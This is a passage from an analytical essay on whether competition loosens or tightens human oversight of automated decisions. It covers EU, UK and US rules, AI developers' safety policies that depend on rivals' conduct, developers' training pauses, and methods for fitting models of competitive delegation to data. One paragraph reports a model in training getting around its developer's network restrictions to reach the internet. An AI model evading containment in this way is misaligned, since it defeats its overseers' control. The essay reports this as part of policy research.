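When the laggards catch up, the spread falls by more than half and the average rises, even though country D has loosened its rule. Someone who followed only country D would think a race to the bottom had begun. The last two columns have the same average, but the rules converge in only one of them.

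The second-to-last row measures catching up, which economists call beta-convergence. It is negative when countries that started out lax tighten more, or loosen less, than strict ones. A negative value doesn't guarantee that the spread falls. If countries A and D swapped scores, the laxer country would have overtaken the stricter one, but the spread across the four countries would be the same as before.

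Averaging also gives every step on the scale equal weight. For a test of competitive delegation, the step between 2 and 3 matters most, because below 3 the insurer can refuse a claim before anyone has looked at it. Researchers should report how many countries score below 3 and how many score 3 or above, as well as the average.

### Other reasons for rules to become alike

Holzinger and Knill list five causes of policy convergence, including regulatory competition. International law can require countries to have similar rules, and a powerful country or lender can force them on a weaker one. Governments can also learn from or copy each other without any economic pressure. Or they may adopt similar rules because they are responding separately to the same problem.

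Competition doesn't always weaken rules. David Vogel, a political scientist, argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that strict rules in a large market can spread. His best-known example is California's limits on car emissions, which manufacturers had to meet to sell cars there. Anu Bradford, a law professor, calls a similar process the "Brussels effect". Companies that must follow EU rules for European customers sometimes follow them everywhere, because running two versions of a product would cost more.

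Theorists often distinguish rules about products from rules about how companies make them. Holzinger and Knill report wide agreement that competition pushes production rules toward those of the laxest country, because strict rules raise costs for domestic firms. For product rules, the outcome depends largely on whether strict countries can keep out goods that don't comply.

Rules on automated decisions usually protect people in a particular place, wherever the software runs. This is true even though human review looks like part of production, since it costs money and customers can't see it. A foreign insurer that sells policies in Germany can't undercut German insurers by ignoring the rules that protect German customers. The pressure to loosen these rules should therefore be fairly weak for insurance and stronger where governments compete to attract AI companies.

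The Brussels effect should be weak for insurance too, because an insurer can keep its adjusters for German claims and drop them elsewhere. It should be stronger for rules about how developers train AI models, since training a separate model for each market would be very expensive.

Environmental policy is a useful precedent. Knill, Sommerer and Holzinger, in *Degree and direction of environmental policy convergence*, asked whether countries' rules had become more alike and whether they had become stricter. Their wider project covered 40 kinds of environmental policy in 24 countries from 1970 to 2000. In a 2008 article from that project, the same researchers reported strong convergence, which they attributed mainly to international law and communication between governments. They found no clear effect of regulatory competition. The rules also became stricter, although many people had expected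 globalization to weaken them.

### Laws on automated decisions

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has barred companies and public bodies from using software alone to make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention. On the scale above, Article 22 would score about 3 where the ban applies and 2 where the contract or consent exception applies.

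In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions. One change would have made clear that a company could rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made the same complaint.

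The proposal then met resistance from national governments. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated February 20, was a draft for member states to discuss. EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the change to Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In *The Digital Omnibus*, it credits objections from civil society, academics, data protection authorities and others. EDRi is a campaign group and has reason to think that campaigning works, but those objections are the kind of counter-mobilization that Jedlička expects. The draft was only a negotiating position, and the European Parliament still had to agree to any change.

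The UK did loosen its rule. It had kept a copy of Article 22 when it left the EU, but section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Companies can now automate most decisions if they tell people, let them contest the result and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. A British insurer could therefore let software refuse a theft claim, but would have much less freedom with an injury claim.

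The UK regulator's guidance on the new rules was still a draft when its consultation closed on May 29, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. Someone coding the rules for a dataset would want the final version, because it affects how much human involvement a company must show.

For theft claims, the EU and the UK both started at about 3, and the UK moved to 2. That lowered the average from 3 to 2.5 and raised the spread from zero, so the rules became looser and less alike. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes this change, together with one on reusing personal data, as the UK's most material divergence from the GDPR since Brexit.

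The order of events is only weak evidence of regulatory competition. The UK law passed in June 2025 and the Commission made its proposal five months later, but British ministers had already consulted on abolishing Article 22 in 2021, and both governments were worried about slow growth. The UK law also covers decisions in which no foreign company competes, which suggests that its supporters wanted less regulation in general. If the EU had felt strong pressure to follow, member states would have been less likely to resist.

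Access to the EU market also limits how far the UK can diverge from EU rules. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to the UK only while the Commission considers British data protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission renewed that finding in December 2025, knowing about the new law, so the limit isn't very tight.

### Oversight, audits and disclosure

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can monitor, override and stop them. Organizations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them. Except for some biometric identification, the law doesn't require a person to confirm each result, so an employer could comply while checking very few decisions.

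These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that the Council and Parliament adopted their positions on the change in March. Member states confirmed a compromise on May 13, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The National Law Review reported in July that the change had entered into force. Most high-risk systems now have until December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until August 2028.

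A delay is hard to score because the text of the oversight duty is no weaker, but nobody has to follow it for another 16 months. A study that used the date of adoption would record no change, while one that used the date of application would record a temporary loosening. The Commission's stated reason was that technical standards weren't ready, which is not a response to competition, although companies had also lobbied for more time.

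Some US states have moved toward more human review. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. Later that year, Texas banned insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make such refusals, and in 2026 Arizona began requiring a medical director to review them. Illinois has required a licensed professional to review and approve AI-generated therapy plans since August 2025. Patients and insurers can't easily leave a state to avoid these laws, so states risk losing little business by passing them.

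California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 address the safety practices of AI developers and call for disclosure or audits. None of them requires a person to check a refused claim.

| Rule | Applies from | Must a person check before the decision takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 2018 | Yes for serious decisions, unless an exception applies |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act | February 2026 | Usually not, but stricter limits apply to sensitive data |
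| EU AI Act, human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 | Rarely |
| California and Arizona, refusals of medical care | 2025 and 2026 | Yes |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 2026 and 2027 | No |

Only some of the laws that mention AI oversight require human review, and those requirements have changed in both directions, with new ones in American health care and a looser rule in the UK. Counting every law that mentions oversight would make the rise in state legislation look like a stronger move toward human control than it is.

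### Safety policies that mention rivals

AI developers also write oversight rules for themselves, and some of these rules refer directly to competitors, which laws rarely do. The rules mainly concern catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, rather than ordinary decisions about customers, but they show what companies intend to do about safety when rivals do less.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. A footnote in the October 2024 version added that the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained that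 unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the remaining commitments depend on what rivals do. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building such a model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that capability level have strong safeguards, it will delay until it at least matches them. If one rival finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

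OpenAI had a similar clause earlier, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The clause allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

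Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards that score 3. If the other conditions held, OpenAI could go down to 4 but not to 3. The scores would converge toward the bottom, with the average falling from 5.5 to 3.5 and the gap from five points to one. The last condition keeps OpenAI from undercutting the rival and giving it a reason to go lower still, but it also lets the least careful developer determine how low OpenAI can go.

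Anthropic's clauses can make the company less cautious or more cautious. They release it from a delay when it loses its lead, and they push it to improve when rivals become more careful. Both companies have therefore stated in writing that their caution depends partly on their competitors. These statements are very direct evidence of rivalry, but they are evidence of intentions and don't show how large the effect would be.

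### Pauses and matched promises

In 2026, the two companies acted more cautiously than these clauses required. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that its agents had been involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the company's highest category of cyber risk. OpenAI also made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20 percent to the computing needed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

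On September 20, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic didn't wait for OpenAI and released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, two days after the incident. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

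Anthropic announced its own six-week delay on November 30, moving the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling the six weeks "substantial", because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would halve it.

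These pauses count against the claim that competition makes caution impossible. But they were short, and two followed security failures that could have seriously harmed the companies, so even a monopolist would probably have stopped. The pauses also can't show whether OpenAI resumed after 11 days because it had fixed the problem or because it couldn't risk waiting longer.

Outsiders can't easily check the length of a delay, either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. Its author still believes something was delayed, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors.

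The clearest case of one developer matching another was a move toward more oversight. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged to match this. A pledge is easier to make than a pause, so a researcher should record when evaluators start work and what they can see.

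An AI developer can come under more scrutiny without slowing down. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff that autumn. According to the Associated Press, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic wants the law to require longer waits than it has adopted voluntarily, which is the best sign that rivalry keeps developers from being more cautious on their own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation alongside voluntary steps by his company, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarizes both. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new leading model for research on making the next one more capable. Amodei wants the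 law to make all leading developers wait 60 to 90 days after a large improvement, and would let regulators extend that.

If a company would wait at least four times as long when its competitors had to do the same, its behavior fits competitive delegation models. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms automate more when they choose alone than under a binding agreement. OpenAI also called for shared safety standards on the same day. By contrast, many fast-trading firms that had survived the speed race opposed rules to slow it.

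Self-interest could also explain the proposal. Proposing a long wait does the company no harm if Congress never passes it, and strict rules may be easier for large companies than for small ones. Amodei also calls the 14 days a first step. His essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a reputation for safety was probably worth something to investors. It would be stronger evidence if the company supported a specific bill that would delay its own products and spent money to get it passed.

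### From a few cases to a panel

These cases are too few to show that developers are converging on stricter oversight. With two companies, the spread is just the gap between them. If each company changed its policy by small random steps, the gap would narrow about half the time, so narrowing over one period is weak evidence of a trend.

The companies also face the same shocks. OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into real systems during tests, which gave each a reason to tighten its controls regardless of what the other did. As with Manski's reflection problem, an event that affects only one company helps show whether the other responds to it. The September incident affected only OpenAI, and Anthropic disclosed its training delay the following month, but it said the reason for the delay was to protect its model from theft.

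Laws can also make policies alike. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address specific regulatory obligations. If several developers publish similar documents because a law requires them to, the similarity doesn't show whether they react to one another.

The texts are also vague enough that two careful readers could disagree about what counts as a "significant lead" or a "strong argument". They could also disagree about whether Anthropic's February policy was stricter or looser than the one before it, because it dropped the pledge to pause but added regular public reports on risk. A single score would hide these opposing changes, so coders should score the conditions for pausing, outside review and disclosure separately, and report how often they agree.

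A larger dataset would help with most of these problems. Each row could describe one kind of decision in one jurisdiction in one year, such as refusals of medical care in Texas in 2026. Coders would record whether a person has to check the decision, whether the check has to happen before the decision takes effect, what exceptions exist and how regulators enforce the rule. They would record the dates of proposal, adoption and application separately, and include repeals and failed proposals. Otherwise, the dataset would omit the Commission's attempt to loosen Article 22 if it never became law.

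Researchers could then estimate

ΔSᵢₜ = ρCᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + κNᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + τₜ + eᵢₜ

where S is the strictness score in jurisdiction i. C is the gap between the average score of its economic competitors and its own score. N is the same gap for places that share its language or legal tradition, which it might simply copy. τ and e have the same meaning as in the earlier regression on insurers. If ρ is 0.1, a country whose rule is two points stricter than its competitors' loosens it by 0.2 points a year. A race to the bottom also requires ρ to be larger when competitors are laxer than when they are stricter, so researchers should estimate the two cases separately.

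The 27 EU countries should count as one jurisdiction for Article 22 because they share a single regulation. The 50 US states are more promising for a test because they pass their own insurance laws. Copied wording would help identify imitation. Competition is the likely reason if states loosen their rules for AI companies, which can move, but still require human review when insurers, which must operate where patients live, refuse medical care. If states loosen both sets of rules at the same pace, competition probably isn't the reason. The scores would still describe only what the law requires. Holzinger and Knill warn that adopting a program is a poor predictor of carrying it out, so researchers would also need insurers' review rates to see whether anyone reads the claims.

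## Fitting the models to data: methods and attempts so far

The evidence so far gives rough values for two of the model's four parameters. Studies of robots and AI hiring suggest that σ, the growth advantage of automating firms, is about 2 points a year. Experiments and data from German gas stations put b, the rate of rival-driven switching, between zero and 0.3. But these values come from different industries and periods, and nobody seems to have checked whether a single set of values can reproduce what happened in one market. To do that, researchers have to fit all four parameters together to the same data.

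### Fitting a curve step by step

The AI adoption scores that Yu and colleagues derived from company filings are enough for a small example of the method. The scores don't measure human review, so the example doesn't test competitive delegation.

The first step is to choose the facts to match. The share of S&P 500 companies at the top two adoption levels was 4.9 percent in 2022, 10.2 percent in 2023, 15.4 percent in 2024 and 21.4 percent in 2025. Suppose a researcher tries to match the figures for 2023 and 2024 and holds back the one for 2025. She starts the model at 4.9 percent, picks trial values for the parameters and simulates the next two years. She squares the gap between the simulation and the data in each year, adds the two squares, and searches for the parameter values that make the total as small as possible. Finally, she runs the best-fitting version forward to 2025 and compares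 the result with the figure she held back.

The table shows the results for three versions of the model, all without reversals.

| Version | Best values | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (held back) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent switching only | m = 0.058 | 10.3% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Selection and rival-driven switching only | σ + b = 0.645 | 8.9% | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| All three | m = 0.054, σ + b = 0.044 | 10.2% | 15.4% | 20.5% |
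| Actual share | | 10.2% | 15.4% | 21.4% |

The version without independent switching misses the 2025 figure by 5 points, and the other two miss it by about 1. The reason is easiest to see in the log-odds, the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). Dividing the model's equation by x(1 − x) gives the yearly change in the log-odds:

m/x + σ + b − r/(1 − x)

The yearly rise in the log-odds slowed from 0.79 to 0.47 and then to 0.40. Selection and rival-driven switching alone would have kept it constant. Independent switching produces this kind of slowdown, because m/x shrinks as x grows.

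But this is weak evidence against rivalry, because setting m to 0.039 and σ + b to 0.2 gives 9.9, 15.5 and 21.7 percent, which is also very close to the data. The error for 2023 amounts to one or two companies. So even with a held-back year, the researcher can't distinguish a σ + b of 0.04 from one of 0.2.

The starting date also helped. Between 2021 and 2022 the share rose only from 4.5 to 4.9 percent, whereas an m of 0.058 would have raised it to nearly 10. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and either it led many companies to adopt AI at once or it led them to write more about AI in their filings. A model fitted to the data up to 2022 would not have predicted the faster rise that followed.

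### If selection explained the whole rise

The same figures show how large σ would have to be for selection alone to account for the rise. When the share rises from 5 to 21 percent, the odds go from 1:19 to roughly 1:3.8, and the log-odds rise by 1.62. Over three years, that is a slope of 0.54 a year. Since e^0.54 is about 1.72, the sales of automating firms would have to grow by 72 percent a year relative to everyone else's.

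Economists have measured growth differences of about 2 to 6 percentage points a year for robots and AI hiring. Three years of selection would have raised the share from 5 percent to 5.3 percent at a difference of 2 points, and to 5.9 percent at 5.6 points, the highest estimate. Nearly all of the rise must therefore have come from companies changing what they did, or at least what they reported.

The data also count companies rather than output, which makes the selection reading even less plausible. A company that doubles its sales is still one company, so faster growth can raise the count only by bringing a company into the index. To estimate selection, a researcher would have to weight each company by its sales.

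Weighting would change the level considerably. In Yu and colleagues' summary statistics for all ten years, companies at the top two levels account for 7 percent of the yearly scores but 14 percent of the employees. Weighting might not change the slope, because if it doubled the odds in every year, the log-odds would still rise by 0.54 a year. The slope would change only if large companies adopted earlier or later than small ones.

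### Simulated moments and Bayesian inference

Fitting a curve with one or two parameters takes a few minutes. For a simulation with hundreds of insurers that react to one another, economists often use the simulated method of moments, which they developed in the late 1980s. A moment is a summary of the data, such as an average or a correlation. Researchers look for the parameter values θ that minimize

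Q(θ) = Σ wₖ[dₖ − sₖ(θ)]²

where dₖ is the k-th fact in the data, sₖ(θ) is the average of the same quantity over many simulated runs, and wₖ is a weight. Facts that the researchers know precisely get more weight.

For the motor insurers, the facts could include the gap in sales growth between automating firms and the rest, the fraction of insurers that drop review each year when their rivals have automated, the same fraction when their rivals haven't, and the fraction that restore review. Researchers need at least four facts to estimate four parameters. With six, they can also test the model, because if no set of parameter values comes close to matching all six, the model is probably wrong somewhere.

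Bayesian simulation-based inference produces a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single best set. Researchers begin with a prior, which describes how likely they think each value is before seeing the data. In the simplest version, they might draw 100,000 sets of values from the prior, simulate each one, and keep the 1,000 whose output is closest to the data. The sets they keep approximate the posterior, which describes how plausible each value is after seeing the data. Newer versions train a neural network on the simulations so that researchers need fewer of them.

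In the S&P 500 example, the simulated method of moments would give estimates of 0.054 for m and 0.044 for σ + b, and a careless reader might miss how uncertain they are. A Bayesian analysis would show the uncertainty more clearly, because it would return a long ridge of combinations, from a high m with little rivalry to a lower m with a lot of it.

The Bayesian method can make an assumption look like a finding. Data on the total automated share can't separate σ from b, but if a researcher's prior restricts σ to between 0 and 5 points, the posterior will also lie in that range. Plotting the prior next to the posterior makes this obvious. The method of moments is easier to audit because anyone can see which facts determined the answer. A sensible approach is to use it first, then run the Bayesian version to see how many other values fit about as well.

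Detailed simulations make both methods slow. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) recommends simulations for studying selection pressures, and describes the trade-off between accuracy and tractability as a key challenge. For competitive delegation, a model with four parameters that researchers can estimate is more useful than a realistic one with forty that they can't, even if the simpler model leaves out most of an insurer's business.

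### Recovering known values

Before using either method on real data, researchers should check that it can recover parameter values they already know. They choose values, such as σ = 0.02, m = 0.05, b = 0.10 and r = 0.03, and use the model to generate artificial records for as many insurers and years as the real dataset contains. Then they run the fitting method on these records without using the chosen values. After doing this several hundred times with different values, they compare the estimates with the true values. A method's 90 percent intervals should contain the true value about 90 percent of the time.

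If the artificial records contain only the total automated share, this check will fail for σ and b. The researchers would then know to collect records on individual firms, rather than spend years collecting the wrong data.

The artificial data should have the same flaws as the real data, such as the random scoring errors that can look like reversals in company filings. But a method that passes every check on artificial data can still give wrong answers about real insurers, because the model generated that data. Researchers can detect a wrong model only by comparing its predictions with facts held back from the fitting.

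### Sahoo's erosion rates

The most explicit attempt to give a model of gradual disempowerment real-world numbers comes from Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. The model concerns public institutions and follows their capacity C to contest and change AI recommendations:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ(1 − δDₜ − α)

D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, δ is the yearly erosion caused by delegation, and α is the yearly loss that applies only when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. An institution that delegates everything and leaves its experts idle therefore loses 17 percent of its capacity a year, or half of it in less than four years.

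Sahoo bases the two rates on published research, but the bibliography raises doubts about several of the sources:

- For skill loss of 10 to 20 percent a month, Sahoo cites an article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. It is about remembering words for seconds, and its title denies that such memories fade with time.
- For the 8 percent a year that the British prison service supposedly lost through privatization, he cites a book from 1989. Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992.
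- For the capability an organization loses when people change roles, he cites a paper on superintelligence and corporate capitalism.

The units don't match either. Sahoo cites losses of 10 to 15 percent a month in people's ability to correct AI decisions, then treats them as 10 to 15 percent a year. A loss of 10 percent a month compounds to 72 percent a year. At one point the appendix converts 10 to 20 percent a month into 60 to 95 percent a year, but it still uses 9 percent for α.

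Other modelers assume much faster losses. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* cites studies in which unused cognitive skills have a half-life of weeks to months, whereas a loss of 9 percent a year gives a half-life of more than seven years. Both could be right, the shorter half-life for individuals and the longer one for institutions, which can train new staff and write down what they know. This difference is a reason not to use studies of individual memory to set a rate for institutions.

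Even accurate figures on outsourcing, prisons or memory wouldn't show what happens when an organization delegates to AI. To estimate δ, researchers need to compare organizations that delegate different shares of the same decisions, and test what their staff can still do.

Sahoo uses the US federal budget for validation. He classifies spending as prevention or crisis response and finds that inflation-adjusted spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the economy did. He describes this as a fall from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending. That can't be right, because $150 billion is only about 5 percent of the roughly $2.7 trillion the government spent in 2007. The percentages may be shares of the two categories combined.

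The budget also doesn't measure delegation to AI, of which there was very little for most of the period. Prevention spending could have fallen because Congress had other priorities. If spending did measure capacity, the figures would be evidence against Sahoo's main values. A fall of 39 percent over 17 years is a little under 3 percent a year, whereas an α of 0.09 alone would have removed 80 percent in that time.

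Sahoo also varies δ and α and finds that capacity falls below the point of no return in 8 to 50 years. He concludes that the endpoint is robust because it is the same for all the values he tries. But nothing in the equation can raise capacity, so it has to approach zero as long as an institution keeps delegating a substantial share of its decisions. Adding a term for hiring and training could change the endpoint. Sahoo acknowledges that a proper validation would use more than 30 years of data from many institutions. His suggested indicators, such as how often people challenge AI recommendations, are more useful than his rates.

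### Illustrative values and simulated people

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the values in their model of AI layoffs illustrative and don't claim to have calibrated it. They also calculate results for a grid of values to see whether new firms would enter until there are enough competitors for over-automation to begin. This happens in over 94 percent of the cases that meet their conditions.

That percentage describes the grid, not the probability that real industries are in the trap. One condition is that the sales lost per automated task exceed the cost saving. The grid never lets AI cost more than half a worker's wage, so the saving is always at least half the wage. Lost sales can exceed that only if workers spend more than half their income on their own industry's product. This is true in every case behind the 94 percent, but workers at motor insurers spend nowhere near that share of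 their income on motor insurance.

Moon and Boudreaux propose measures of decision-making power but have no data for them yet. They recommend that organizations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and the results would be valuable for estimating r.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose running part of this test by periodically switching off the AI and measuring how well people do without it. They try this and three other measures on 1,000 simulated people who always use AI, never use it, or use it half the time. The simulated people learn about 48 times as fast from working alone as from working with AI, so the finding that heavy users end up less skilled follows from the assumptions.

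Di Santi and Florida write that their simulation isn't meant to estimate how quickly real people lose skills, and that studies of human subjects would have to supply those numbers. It tests only whether their measures can distinguish patterns of AI use. In one set of runs, one measure didn't clearly do so. The yearly-style drift in unaided performance averaged −0.0004 for people who always use AI and 0.0001 for those who use it half the time, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.004 in both cases. Skills may have already settled by the end of the simulation, when the researchers took the measurement. An insurer that first tests its adjusters five years after automating could likewise see no change and miss an earlier decline.

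A model can also be called "calibrated" without being fitted to data. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates firms that adopt AI partly because their peers have, which is close to b. Its calibrated values, 0.30 and 0.22, aren't based on facts about real firms and only adjust the threshold at which rule-following firms buy insurance, so that those firms buy some.

### Races in the laboratory

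Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) compared an evolutionary model of an AI race with people's actual choices in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. But each Unsafe choice raised the chance that a player would suffer a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

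The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor was the opponent's last move. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, which looks like rival-driven switching.

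The result for falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among players who had just chosen Safe against a Safe opponent, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that respond to the opponent's last move but differ in their first move. More successful strategies spread, and players sometimes change strategy at random. The best fit has very weak selection, with a strength of 0.01 compared with 2 in the standard setting, so noise accounts for much of the behavior in the fitted model. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that the standard setting predicts 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9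 percent Unsafe play at low, medium and high risk. The people in the experiment showed no such sharp drop between medium and high risk, which helps explain why the fit needs weak selection.

The model has been calibrated but not yet validated, because the researchers chose the four strategies after seeing how people behaved, then compared the model with that same behavior. They could preregister the effect of the opponent's last move as the main prediction of a second experiment. That experiment should also include people who play without an opponent. Everyone in the first experiment had one, so the data can't show how much rivalry matters.

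Replacing the people with language models would be cheaper but doesn't look promising. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that a Qwen model never chose Unsafe at any risk level when the instructions described a technology race. When the story changed but the rules stayed the same, it chose Unsafe up to about 33 percent of the time. A simulation of firms run by such models might therefore reflect the wording of the prompts more than the strength of competition.

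A pricing experiment is closer to the decisions that insurers face. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), between 45 and 86 percent of participants used an algorithm, depending on the round and the treatment. Use was higher when the algorithm only recommended a price than when it set the price itself, and use declined significantly over repeated games. Researchers could estimate r among laboratory participants from records of who stopped delegating and after what results. Real firms probably stop delegating less easily, since they may have to hire and train staff first.

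### A study of 100 insurers

A feasible study could follow 100 motor insurers that still review windshield claims. Regulators could collect the data, since US state regulators already examine insurers' claims files and in 2022 surveyed 193 car insurers about their use of AI. The researchers would fit the model to existing logs from 2023 to 2026, including those of insurers that have already dropped review, and then forecast the next four years.

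| Parameter | Data that would fix it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Sales of insurers with similar software but different review rates, before and after they drop review, including insurers that close | Better-managed insurers may automate first |
| m | Dates when insurers with no automated rivals drop review, the price and version of their software, and what their adjusters' checks save | Only planted errors reveal how many mistakes adjusters catch |
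| b | Dates when insurers drop review after an outside order, such as one from a foreign parent, automates a rival | Such orders may be rare |
| r | Dates when insurers restore review, the reasons, the cost, and failed attempts | Few cases |

The researchers should register forecasts that differ between the explanations. Suppose half of the 100 insurers face rivals that have all automated, and the other half face rivals that haven't. The next table shows how many insurers would drop review within four years in a version of the model with rivalry and in one without.

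| Insurers that drop review within four years | m = 0.05, b = 0.10 | m = 0.10, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Of 50 with automated rivals | 24 | 17 |
| Of 50 without automated rivals | 9 | 17 |
| Total | 33 | 34 |

The forecast should be about the gap between the two groups. A forecast of how many insurers drop review overall would be useless for this purpose, because the totals are almost the same. The study would probably detect a b of 0.10, since the estimated effect would be about three times its standard error, but it would probably miss a b of 0.03.

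Detecting σ would be harder. If insurers' sales growth varies by 10 points a year for unrelated reasons, comparing 50 automating insurers with 50 others for four years gives a standard error of about 1 point at best. A true σ of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from zero. If some insurers have several good years in a row for unrelated reasons, the standard error could be closer to 2 points. Researchers would need several hundred insurers or a longer period. An r of 0.03 would produce only about six reversals among the 50 automating insurers in four years, so the study should treat each kind of claim separately and interview the managers involved.

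A constant r may also be wrong. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, unused skills decay, which makes it harder to return to working without AI. With the paper's values, which are also illustrative, a population switches to widespread AI use once the basic benefit of AI reaches about 0.93, on a scale where skilled work without AI is worth 1. It switches back only if that benefit falls to about 0.33. The study could check for skill decay by giving adjusters a set of claims each year to settle without software. If their accuracy falls and reversals become rarer even among insurers that want to restore review, r should depend on how long an insurer has been automated.

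The registration should include the code, the rule for deciding when an insurer has dropped review, and the size of b below which the researchers would abandon the rivalry explanation. It should also include a simple benchmark, such as assuming that each group keeps dropping review at its 2026 rate. If the fitted model predicts no better than the benchmark, its parameters are of little use, even if it matched the earlier years well.
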